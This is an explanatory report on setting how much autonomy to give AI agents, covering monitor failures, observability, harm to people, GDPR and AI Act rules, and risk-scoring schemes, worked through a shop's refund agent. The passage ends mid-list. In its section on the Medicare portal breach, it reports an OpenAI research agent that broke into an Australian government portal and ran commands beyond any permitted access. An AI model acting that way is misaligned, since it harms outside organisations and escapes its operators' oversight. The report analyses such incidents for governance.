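Software that monitors an AI component can fail unnoticed, just as the component can. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) examined six months of records from a healthcare practice's software platform built by coding agents, and interviewed the platform's operator twice. She had no formal training in software engineering, so she couldn't supervise the agents by reading all their code.

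She delegated the programming and much of the technical review, but kept control of decisions with lasting effects. She approved each approach before the agents implemented it and decided which of their suggested lessons became permanent project rules. Nothing reached production without her approval, and system permissions blocked the agents from accessing production data.

This worked well for anything she could try out in a test copy of the platform, such as whether a page behaved properly. She couldn't see for herself whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, and in these areas the supervision failed:

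- Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks don't run and 2 fail, such a report shows 88 out of 90, or 98%.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

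The mistaken repairs were the most consequential of these incidents, and they are a reason to treat a monitor that can make changes as another component with delegated authority. A false alarm does less damage if it only pauses an agent than if it starts rewriting data.

The operator tested her checks by recreating failures and confirming that the checks caught them. The same practice helped Wu, who found 67 checks that had passed for months because they were running empty code. Ferris and Bonilla compared the operator's checks with four public security references she hadn't consulted and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is respectable for checks that grew mostly out of past failures, but it doesn't show that each check works. Their study follows one project with no comparison, so it can't show that her methods reduced defects. Its account of how monitors fail is more useful,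 particularly because Wu found similar failures in an unrelated system.

### Lowering delegation when observability falls

A fall in observability should lower the permitted delegation even if the model is as good as before. If a company will accept a loss of at most $B$ before anyone notices an error, the earlier formula gives a limit on the rate of changes:

$$n \le \frac{B}{p \times c \times T}$$

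With a tolerance of 40 dollars and hourly checks, the component may make 40 changes an hour. If the monitoring fails and nobody will check until the next day, the limit falls to fewer than two an hour. The company could hold the remaining changes for approval or pause the component until the monitoring works again. It should respond similarly if someone connects a tool that bypasses the log, or if a new model produces less explanation of its actions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* argues more generally that the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust increasingly autonomous systems.

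The company needs to know when its monitoring fails, so it should treat a missing signal as a warning. A monitor can send a regular message to confirm that it is running, and a separate system can raise the alarm when the message doesn't arrive. Wu adds that an alarm must not travel through the system it monitors, a rule that came out of a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed.

Caution of this kind leaves some tasks unfinished. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested software that can withhold a tool's result from the agent when the result fails a check. With faults in a quarter of cases, the agent answered 67% of its tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without the software, about 25% of answers were wrong. Leaving a third of tasks unanswered is worthwhile for payments, but may not be for a service where people suffer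 if they get no answer. Such a service should pass the unanswered tasks to a person.

Better observability reduces the number of errors that accumulate and helps people use whatever recovery is available. It does little about a single error that is both severe and permanent, so it doesn't always justify more delegation.

### Rating the refund agent's observability

The shop's agent rates medium for observability, where higher is better. The payment service records every refund, and the mail system keeps every email. The shop can also tell whose authority the agent used, because there is only one agent and it works under one standing instruction.

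The shop will find it much harder to see whether a refund was justified. The accounting software copies the agent's entries, so the books match the agent's records even when a refund is wrong. Customers will complain if a promised refund doesn't arrive, but few will report one they shouldn't have received. The shop may therefore hear about most underpayments but hardly any overpayments.

Each day, an employee could check 30 of the roughly 333 refunds against the customers' messages. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the sample has about a 26% chance of including at least one wrong refund. If a fault raises the error rate to 10%, the chance is about 96%. Provided the employee recognises wrong refunds, daily sampling would probably catch a serious fault within a day, but isolated errors could go unseen for much longer.

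The shop could raise the rating to high by combining this sample with a daily program that matches the payment service's records against orders and earlier refunds. It would also need to log every order lookup and record the message and rule behind each refund. If the daily comparison stops running, the rating should fall back to medium, and the shop should lower the agent's daily refund limit until someone fixes it.

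## Operational impact and consequences for people

The estimates in the previous sections multiplied the number of errors by a cost per error, but that cost is hard to estimate. An error can disrupt the services and processes that depend on a component, and it can harm people, including some with no connection to the organisation. The PocketOS deletion did both, affecting the rental businesses and their customers. An organisation that measures only the disruption to its own work will miss some harms to people.

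### What an error does to the operation

Operational impact depends partly on how critical the process is, meaning how long the organisation could manage without it. If the shop's agent stops, employees can answer complaints themselves, but customers wait longer. If the agent's faulty payments lead the bank to freeze the shop's account, the shop can't pay its suppliers.

The impact of an error also depends on the systems that use the component's output. An error may hardly affect a system that can fall back on another source.

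An agent's normal volume can be a poor guide to its volume during a fault. The shop's agent pays about 333 refunds a day because roughly that many customers have a claim, but a fault that makes it repeat refunds on old orders has no similar limit. At one refund a second and 100 dollars each, the shop would lose 360,000 dollars in an hour. If the agent were paused whenever unreviewed refunds reached 15,000 dollars, it would stop after two and a half minutes.

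Errors also do more damage when they happen together. Ten employees who handle refunds will mostly make different mistakes, but a single model may make the same mistake in every similar case. If each of $n$ refunds is wrong with probability $p$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average number of wrong refunds is $np$ whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical month departs from that average, is

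$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

For 10,000 refunds a month and an error rate of 1%:

| Correlation between errors | Average wrong refunds a month | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of 0.01 between the agent's errors is too small to notice in a handful of cases, but it makes the monthly total ten times as variable. In the extreme case, the agent gets every refund wrong in one month out of a hundred and none wrong in the others. A shop that had watched the agent for a year would probably have seen no errors.

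The shop therefore needs to consider the largest plausible loss as well as the average. Suppose the repeated-refund fault has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any month and would cost 360,000 dollars. It adds only 360 dollars to the average monthly loss, compared with 4,000 dollars from ordinary errors, but a shop with 50,000 dollars in the bank wouldn't survive a loss that large. The shop can use the average to decide whether the agent is worth having, and the largest plausible loss to decide where to put the caps.

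Deciding what is plausible takes judgement. A cautious rule is to assume that the component will do the worst its enforced limits allow until someone could stop it. This will often overstate the danger, but nobody has to guess the probability of a fault that has never happened.

### What an error does to people

An error can affect people's rights, health, money, dignity or access to services. Four questions help to judge how serious the effect is:

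- How many people does it reach? A wrongly refused refund affects one customer, while a mistake in running a power grid can affect a whole city.
- How vulnerable are they? Losing 40 dollars is a nuisance to one customer and a week's food to another.
- How long does it last? A wrongly suspended account may be back in an hour, while a rejected job application can change someone's career.
- Can they contest it? They need to know that a decision was made about them, understand it well enough to object, and reach someone with the power to change it.

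Ranking errors by their consequences for people can produce quite a different order from ranking them by their cost to the organisation. For example, a shop's AI agent might refund 40 dollars for a lamp that arrived intact, or refuse a 40-dollar refund to a customer whose lamp arrived broken.

| | Unjustified refund | Unjustified refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the shop's account | It loses 40 dollars | It keeps 40 dollars that it owes |
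| Who bears the harm | The shop | The customer |
| Who can put it right | The shop, usually with the customer's help | The shop alone, once it knows |
| How the shop finds out | By checking refunds | If the customer persists |
| Harm besides the money | Very little | Wasted time, no working lamp, and the suggestion that the customer lied |

Suppose the agent refuses 500 claims a month and one refusal in ten is wrong. Fifty customers lose a total of 2,000 dollars, which appears as a saving in the shop's accounts. Refusals look like the agent's safest decisions if they are judged by their cost to the shop. An unjustified refund of 100 dollars costs the shop more than any single refusal costs a customer, but it arguably does less harm to anyone's life.

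The shop could let the agent approve claims but not reject them. An employee would then decide about 17 doubtful claims a day, which takes less than an hour at three minutes each. This protects customers only if the agent identifies the doubtful claims, and it may cost the shop money if the employee is more generous than the agent. It still seems a better use of an hour than checking refunds that customers are happy with. Customers who object to a refusal should also reach a person, since the same model is likely to repeat its mistake when it rereads the complaint.

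### Why organisations underrate the harm

The organisation that deploys a component gets the savings but bears only part of the harm. Let $b$ be its benefit per case, $p$ the probability of an error, $H$ the total harm from an error, and $s$ the share of that harm that falls on the organisation. The organisation gains from delegation when $b > psH$, but there is a net benefit across everyone affected only when $b > pH$.

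Suppose automating a decision saves 2 dollars per case, 1% of decisions are wrong, and each wrong one does 500 dollars of harm. If the organisation bears 100 dollars of that harm in complaints and compensation, its expected loss is 1 dollar per case, so it goes ahead. The total expected harm is 5 dollars per case, so automation leaves people as a whole 3 dollars worse off per case on average.

This can happen without bad faith. The organisation may underestimate $H$ because it learns about harm mostly from complaints, which miss people who give up or never discover what caused their problem.

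Liability and lost customers increase the organisation's share. Bad publicity can even push $s$ above 1, making the organisation too cautious, but only if people find out who caused the harm. An organisation can correct some of the bias by having someone who doesn't gain from the savings make the estimate, and by counting harm to outsiders in full. Structured questions may also help, such as those in the scoring questionnaire that Canada's federal departments complete before automating a decision.

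### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an AI agent harmed an organisation that had no part in deploying it. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

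OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without logging in. The agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. Services Australia did not know about this for almost three months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
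| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

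Officials described the direct effects as small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Albanese said at first that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, though they were still examining which other government systems it had affected. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

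By November, Albanese was calling the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way to regain access.

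The incident still harmed outsiders. Services Australia's staff had to investigate and secure the system the agent had entered, and researchers lost a portal that many of them used. The harm seems to have been small more because of what the portal held than because of any limit on the agent. Services Australia holds data on 27.5 million Australians, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Officials have said nothing to show that the agent could have reached those records through the portal, so that number is not an estimate of the largest plausible loss. But an organisation whose agent can break into systems it knows little about can't easily rule out a loss on that scale beforehand.

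An assessment based on the agent's purpose would have missed the risk, because research on medical spending sounds harmless and an error would most obviously affect those who read the results. The assessment has to include everyone the component could reach, and the inventory of its access can also help identify them.

Better monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened only part of the 83-day delay, because its security team had documented the incident at least 29 days before the email. During that time the agency didn't know about the vulnerability and couldn't fix it.

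Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. A government review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Either measure would make developers face more of the consequences when their models harm outsiders.

### Article 22 and the high-risk categories

European law already limits some automation according to how it affects people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit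 consent. Under either of these two exceptions, the organisation must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The organisation's costs are irrelevant to this test. The regulation's examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Refusing a 40-dollar refund probably isn't significant enough, although a customer might argue that it denies them a legal right to a remedy for faulty goods.

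An organisation can't always avoid the rule by calling its system's output advice. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, but it may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised for abandoning the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council has since agreed its negotiating position, but the Parliament had not settled its own when White reported on October 22, 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so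 the existing article still applied.

The EU's AI Act uses a list of uses to identify high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes high-risk uses as those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They include sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing people for loans, and acting as a safety component in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Systems with these uses will have to meet extra requirements, including human oversight under Article 14.

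An amendment that, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | May 25, 2018 |
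| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Uses such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products | AI built into products that already have EU safety rules | August 2, 2028 |

The shop's agent is not in a high-risk category, because handling complaints about lamps isn't on the list. That would change if the shop let it assess customers' credit for instalment plans. A list like this is easy to apply, but it classifies a system by its intended use. Researching medical spending isn't on the Commission's list either, so a company that checked only the legal category would have overlooked the risk in the Medicare case.

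### Whether people's interests fit on the same scale as costs

One objection to adding low, medium or high ratings for operational impact and consequences for people is that there is no exchange rate between a company's costs and a person's health or dignity. Another is that many small savings could outweigh one grave harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under electrical equipment at a television station, in great pain, whose rescue would interrupt a World Cup broadcast. Scanlon argues for rescuing him at once, however many people are watching. A company that added up its savings of 3 dollars on each of 10,000 cases could conclude that they outweighed serious harm to one customer if it valued that harm at less than 30,000 dollars.

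One reply is to treat people's interests as fixed limits instead of costs. Robert Nozick called limits of this kind side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An organisation would choose the arrangement $a$ that maximises

$$B(a) - C(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_k(a) \le L_k \ \text{for every } k,$$

where $B$ is the benefit, $C$ the operational cost, $h_k$ the harm of kind $k$ that the arrangement could do to a person, and $L_k$ the limit on that harm. No saving can justify exceeding a limit, so nobody needs to convert dignity into dollars. The AI Act's outright bans, on social scoring for example, work in this way.

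Fixed limits don't remove every trade-off. Almost any action has some small chance of causing grave harm, so a workable limit has to tolerate some probability of it, and choosing that probability is much like weighing the harm against the benefits of acting. Limits can also conflict, as when a hospital's agent that must never release records without consent gets an urgent request about an unconscious patient's allergies. And fifty wrongful refusals by a shop's agent could each stay below every limit but together cause enough harm that the shop should care.

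These problems are less serious for delegation than for ethics in general, because a limit on delegation can stop the component from taking an action alone without forbidding the action. The request about allergies can go to a person, if one is available in time, to weigh privacy against the patient's life. Fixed limits therefore seem right for grave harms, and weighing harms against benefits for lesser ones. The shop might decide that its agent may never send one customer's details to another, accuse anyone of fraud or make a final refusal, however much that would save.

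### Rating the refund agent's impact

The shop's agent has a medium rating for operational impact. The shop can keep selling without it, and employees can take over the complaints, but nothing currently stops a fault from repeating refunds until the account is empty. An enforced cap on total refunds would reduce the rating to low.

Stakeholder consequence is also rated medium. Most errors cost one customer a small amount that the shop can repay, but customers have no assured way to have a person review a refusal. Disclosing someone's address to the wrong person could do far more harm. The rating would fall to low if employees decided all refusals and the agent could open and disclose only the logged-in customer's own records.

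## How the factors are combined into a permitted level of delegation

The shop has rated its refund agent high for security and privacy exposure and medium on the other six factors. It still needs a method for deciding from these ratings whether the agent may pay a refund without asking. An organisation can add the ratings up, multiply them, look them up in a matrix, or set fixed limits that good ratings on other factors can't offset. Different methods can produce quite different permissions from the same ratings.

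### Added scores

With added scores, reviewers answer a list of questions, each answer earns points, and the total determines the level. Federal departments in Canada have to do this when they automate decisions, using the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
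|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A score of up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

The impact questions cover people's rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. Low scores in other areas can lower the level assigned to a system that could cause severe harm. A system that scored all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would reach 31%, which is only Level II, while one that scored nothing for impact and the maximum elsewhere would reach 69%, or Level III. Real systems are rarely this lopsided, since one that can seriously harm people usually handles sensitive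 data as well.

Another 41 questions are worth up to 77 points for mitigation measures, such as audit trails and ways to contest a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of those points reduces its risk score by 15%. A project with 90 risk points (53%, Level III) would drop to 76.5 points (45%, Level II). This assumes that the percentage is calculated from the reduced score, which the published rules don't specify, but the deduction would otherwise have no effect on the level. The deduction is all or nothing, so going from 61 to 62 mitigation points can lower a project by a whole level.

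If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate risk. If nobody can answer questions that should have added 6 of a project's 90 points, the project scores 84 and falls to Level II. Departments repeat the assessment before the system goes live, which gives them a chance to fill the gaps. For an AI agent, it would be safer to score an unknown as the worst case. The founder of PocketOS didn't know that his access token could delete storage volumes, and a rule like Canada's would have given the agent a lower risk score because he didn't know.

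An assessment that adds up the factors can cover many questions with little effort, and outsiders can check the results because departments must publish them. This method seems better suited to making sure that reviewers have considered everything than to deciding what a system may do.

### Multiplied scores

Multiplying makes sense when factors make each other worse, as when a component with broad permissions also acts unsupervised. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses four factors, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, combines as

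$$\text{System risk} = \text{Criticality} \times \text{Autonomy} \times \text{Permission} \times \text{Impact}.$$

Reviewers rate each factor from 1 to 4 and multiply the ratings. According to the online guide *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a product of up to 6 is low risk, 7 to 24 is medium, and 25 or more is high. A component with a 2 on every factor scores 16, which is medium. One with the worst possible impact and a 1 on everything else scores 4, which is low. That low rating is reasonable if a 1 for permission means that the component can hardly do anything, but less so if it means "read-only", because a component that only reads can still disclose what it finds.

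Multiplying the ratings also treats a 4 as twice as bad as a 2, although nobody has measured whether it is. The earlier dollar estimates avoided this problem because probabilities and losses are real quantities.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine multiplication with addition to rank agents at financial institutions. Their score is

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T,$$

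where $I$ is impact from 1 to 10, $A$ is autonomy from 1 to 5, and $T$ measures the agent's tools. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible changes, but $T$ stops at 20. An agent enters the middle tier at 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5.

The cap on $T$ addresses a flaw in simple addition, which can give an agent a high score just for having many read-only tools. One example agent has 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding $I \times A$ to the uncapped tool points gives 32, close to the scores of agents that execute trades. The blended formula gives 9.2, which keeps the agent in the lowest tier.

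Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, giving an agent a greater breadth of tools can raise its tier, so their claim to have proved that it never can is too general. An agent with an impact of 5, an autonomy of 3 and two internal read-only tools scores 9.4. With 40 such tools, it scores 17 and moves up a tier.

Supervision also lowers the score a lot. An agent with an impact of 9 that needs approval for every action can't score above 13.4, whatever its tools. It therefore stays in the lowest tier, which requires only a test of the distribution of its outputs. Whether that is safe depends on how carefully people review its actions before approving them.

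Engineers have much longer experience with multiplied scores in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking the ways a product or process can fail. They traditionally rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and then multiplied the three numbers. Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures that both score 240:

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
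|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors catch most cases, but the rest can kill a customer | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Most cases reach customers, but only annoy them | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores. In 2019 the American and German car industries went further and dropped the product from their joint handbook. AIAG (2019), the American industry body, announced the change, and the German VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) also describes it. Engineers now look up an "action priority" in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then frequency, then detection. By the same reasoning, good monitoring shouldn't be enough to permit an AI component to do something grave and permanent.

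### Matrices

In a matrix, reviewers pick a row and a column and read the permitted level of delegation from the cell where they meet. The designer can set each cell separately, so the levels don't have to follow a formula.

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's safety standard from 2012, has a matrix specifically for software. The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Most safety assessments combine the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, on the grounds that historical data can't reveal how often a software function will fail. Lower numbers in the matrix mean more demanding checks:

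| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs someone or something else to complete the command, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only informs an operator, who needn't act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
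| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At level 4, they only have to run safety tests. If they skip required work at level 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or formally seek acceptance of the risk. Missing knowledge therefore raises the software's recorded risk, unlike in Canada's questionnaire.

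Leaving probability out suits AI models, because their error rates change when their inputs change or someone attacks them. But the matrix sets how much testing a component needs, not what it is permitted to do, and its loss scale is meant for weapons programmes. On that scale, a loss below 100,000 dollars is negligible and one below a million is marginal. A fault that repeated refunds for an hour could cost the shop 360,000 dollars, which would count as marginal even though it would bankrupt the business, so anyone who borrows the matrix has to set their own loss bands.

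*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, uses a matrix to set autonomy directly. A team rates how well defined a task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this kind of task before, and the matrix uses these ratings to assign the task a tier. In Tier 1, the AI assists a person. In Tier 2, a person reviews everything the AI produces. In Tier 3, a person checks a sample, and in Tier 4, the AI works alone within set boundaries.

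| Task definition, verifiability and record | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
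| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven record | Tier 1 trial | Tier 1 trial | No AI |

Even an AI with an excellent record gets full review when an error would be serious. But the table covers only five of the 12 possible combinations of definition, verifiability and record for tasks outside its last two rows. In Bara's example, a team uses Tier 1 for a script that moves live customer data, although the only row for an emerging record would rule out AI for a task with serious consequences. Bara describes the thresholds as estimates and has not tested the framework in the field.

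In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a well-known critique, Cox (2008) examined the usual kind of risk matrix, which combines frequency with severity. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

A risk matrix can rate a risk with a smaller average loss above one with a larger average loss. Suppose a matrix counts a monthly probability of 10% or more as high, and a loss of 10,000 dollars or more as high. An 11% chance of losing 10,500 dollars gets the top rating, with an average loss of 1,155 dollars. A 9% chance of losing 100,000 dollars gets a lower rating, although its average loss is 9,000 dollars. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses Cox's example about fuel leaks to show the same kind of reversal, and favours fully quantitative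 methods.

Cox adds that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Delegation to AI often produces this pattern, because organisations often let agents take small actions but rarely large ones. The criticism applies less to matrices that leave out frequency, like the two above. A delegation matrix also only has to select a suitable control, not rank every pair of risks. But reviewers can still put the same harm in different bands, so a dollar estimate, where one is available, is a useful check on cases near a boundary.

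### Limits that no good score can offset

A fixed limit applies however good the other ratings are. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the reversibility of its actions and the sensitivity of its data. An agent is placed in the highest of three risk tiers if it scores 3 on any dimension or has the fifth level of autonomy, at which the user can only observe.

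One example is a system that advises people on decisions. It handles regulated data, such as medical records, so it gets a 3 for data sensitivity. That score puts it in the top tier, even though its average of 1.42 would have hidden the high score.

Liu and colleagues also average the ratings to distinguish low risk from medium, but the average never changes the result. An agent counts as low risk only if it gets a 1 on every dimension, and a single 2 makes it medium, so the scheme amounts to taking the worst rating.

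With twelve dimensions, an agent will often have at least one high-risk rating. If it had an independent 10% chance of a 3 on each dimension, it would have a 72% chance of being in the top tier. Liu and colleagues rate seven typical agents, placing four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the bottom. They anticipate the objection that the rule is too restrictive, and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

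That is right for grave harms, but a 3 doesn't always indicate one. "Full transaction execution authority" scores a 3 whether the agent can pay 40 dollars or 40 million. The shop's agent would be in the top tier, where the suggested controls include outside validation, regulatory reporting and possibly board approval. Yet Liu and colleagues give their example of a payment agent a 1 for its authority to act, the score for agents that only read or advise, and place it in the middle tier. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

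Fixed limits work better when they specify an effect, such as "no refund above 100 dollars" or "no access to another customer's orders". Software can enforce these limits, and two reviewers will read them the same way.

Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. This prevents safer members from lowering the group's tier, but the tier can still be too low if the agents could cause harm together that none could cause alone. In the ExxonMobil system for repairing drilling data, for example, the sub-agents had combined abilities that no single sub-agent had.

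### Sorting tasks in practice

Singapore's guidance lists the factors to consider and leaves it to each organisation to combine them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now at version 1.5, comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It divides the factors by whether they affect the severity of harm or its likelihood:

| Factors that affect severity | Factors that affect likelihood |
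|---|---|
| How much error the use can tolerate | The agent's autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Scope of the agent's actions | Whether an outside party provides or runs the agent |
| Reversibility of those actions | Complexity of the whole system |

External systems appear on both sides because an agent can damage them and attackers can use them to reach the agent. Observability appears only indirectly, through an organisation's limited view of a supplier's agent.

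The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a company that sells AI agents and uses one for its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. It then sorted the tickets into three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
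| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user who raised it |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a selection of Tier 1 tickets every two weeks. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licences, but the case study gives no error rates.

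The sorting is simple enough for a small company to copy, and it gives the same agent different permissions for different tasks. But Tier 1 looks less safe than Dayos suggests. The company argues that errors there do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but can't undo what the impostor read in the meantime, possibly for two weeks. I also can't tell how an access request in Tier 1 differs from a change to permissions in Tier 3, since granting access usually changes someone's permissions. Dayos may have a rule that separates them, but without one, the wording of a ticket could determine whether anyone reviews it.

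### Confidence that rises with severity

*Toward a Science of Intent* (April 2026) proposes a more formal way to set these limits, a "delegation envelope" that requires more confidence for more severe actions. It doesn't specify how fast the required confidence should rise with severity, but a simple comparison of losses suggests an answer.

Let $q$ be the probability that the action is right, $H$ the harm if it is wrong, $c$ the cost of asking a person, and $r$ the share of errors that the person catches. Acting alone costs $(1-q)H$ on average, and asking costs $c + (1-r)(1-q)H$. Acting alone is cheaper when

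$$q \ge 1 - \frac{c}{rH}.$$

If a review costs 2 dollars and the reviewer catches every error, the required confidence is:

| Harm if the action is wrong | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| $10 | 80% |
| $40 | 95% |
| $100 | 98% |
| $5,000 | 99.96% |

Nobody can verify a claim of 99.96% confidence for a single email, so at that level the shop would do better to require approval or remove the access. The threshold is lower when the reviewer is less careful, because asking then prevents fewer errors. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the threshold for a 40-dollar refund falls to 90%. The refund hasn't become any safer, so a formula like this can only show whether acting or asking is better, not whether either is acceptable.

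*Toward a Science of Intent* also gives an example that needs no probabilities. An AI travel agent may rebook an employee's trip on its own only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it can hold a fare and draft a notice. It has to ask about an increase close to the cap, and it can't change an international trip without approval. Ordinary software can check all three conditions, so this version is more useful to a company than one that relies on the model's confidence. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it on real agents.

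### The refund agent, action by action

The shop could first try to judge the agent as a whole by scoring each factor from 1 to 3. A 3 is always the worst score, so good recoverability gets a 1. The agent gets six 2s and one 3. With the improvements suggested in earlier sections, it would get three 2s and four 1s.

| Method | The agent as it stands | The agent with the improvements |
|---|---|---|
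| Sum, as a share of the possible range | 57%, or Level III on Canada's bands | 21%, or Level I |
| Product, as a share of the maximum | 9%, or Level I | 0.4%, or Level I |
| Worst rating | High | Medium |

The three methods disagree about the same agent, and none of them indicates which of its actions need approval. It is more useful to decide about each action separately:

1. Set the fixed limits, and enforce them outside the model.
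2. For each action, estimate the largest effect that one error could have with those limits in force.
3. Judge whether the shop would notice the error and whether it could undo it. If nobody knows, assume it couldn't.
4. Look up the action's delegation tier in a matrix.
5. Limit the total of all the actions the agent may take alone.

The shop might use this matrix:

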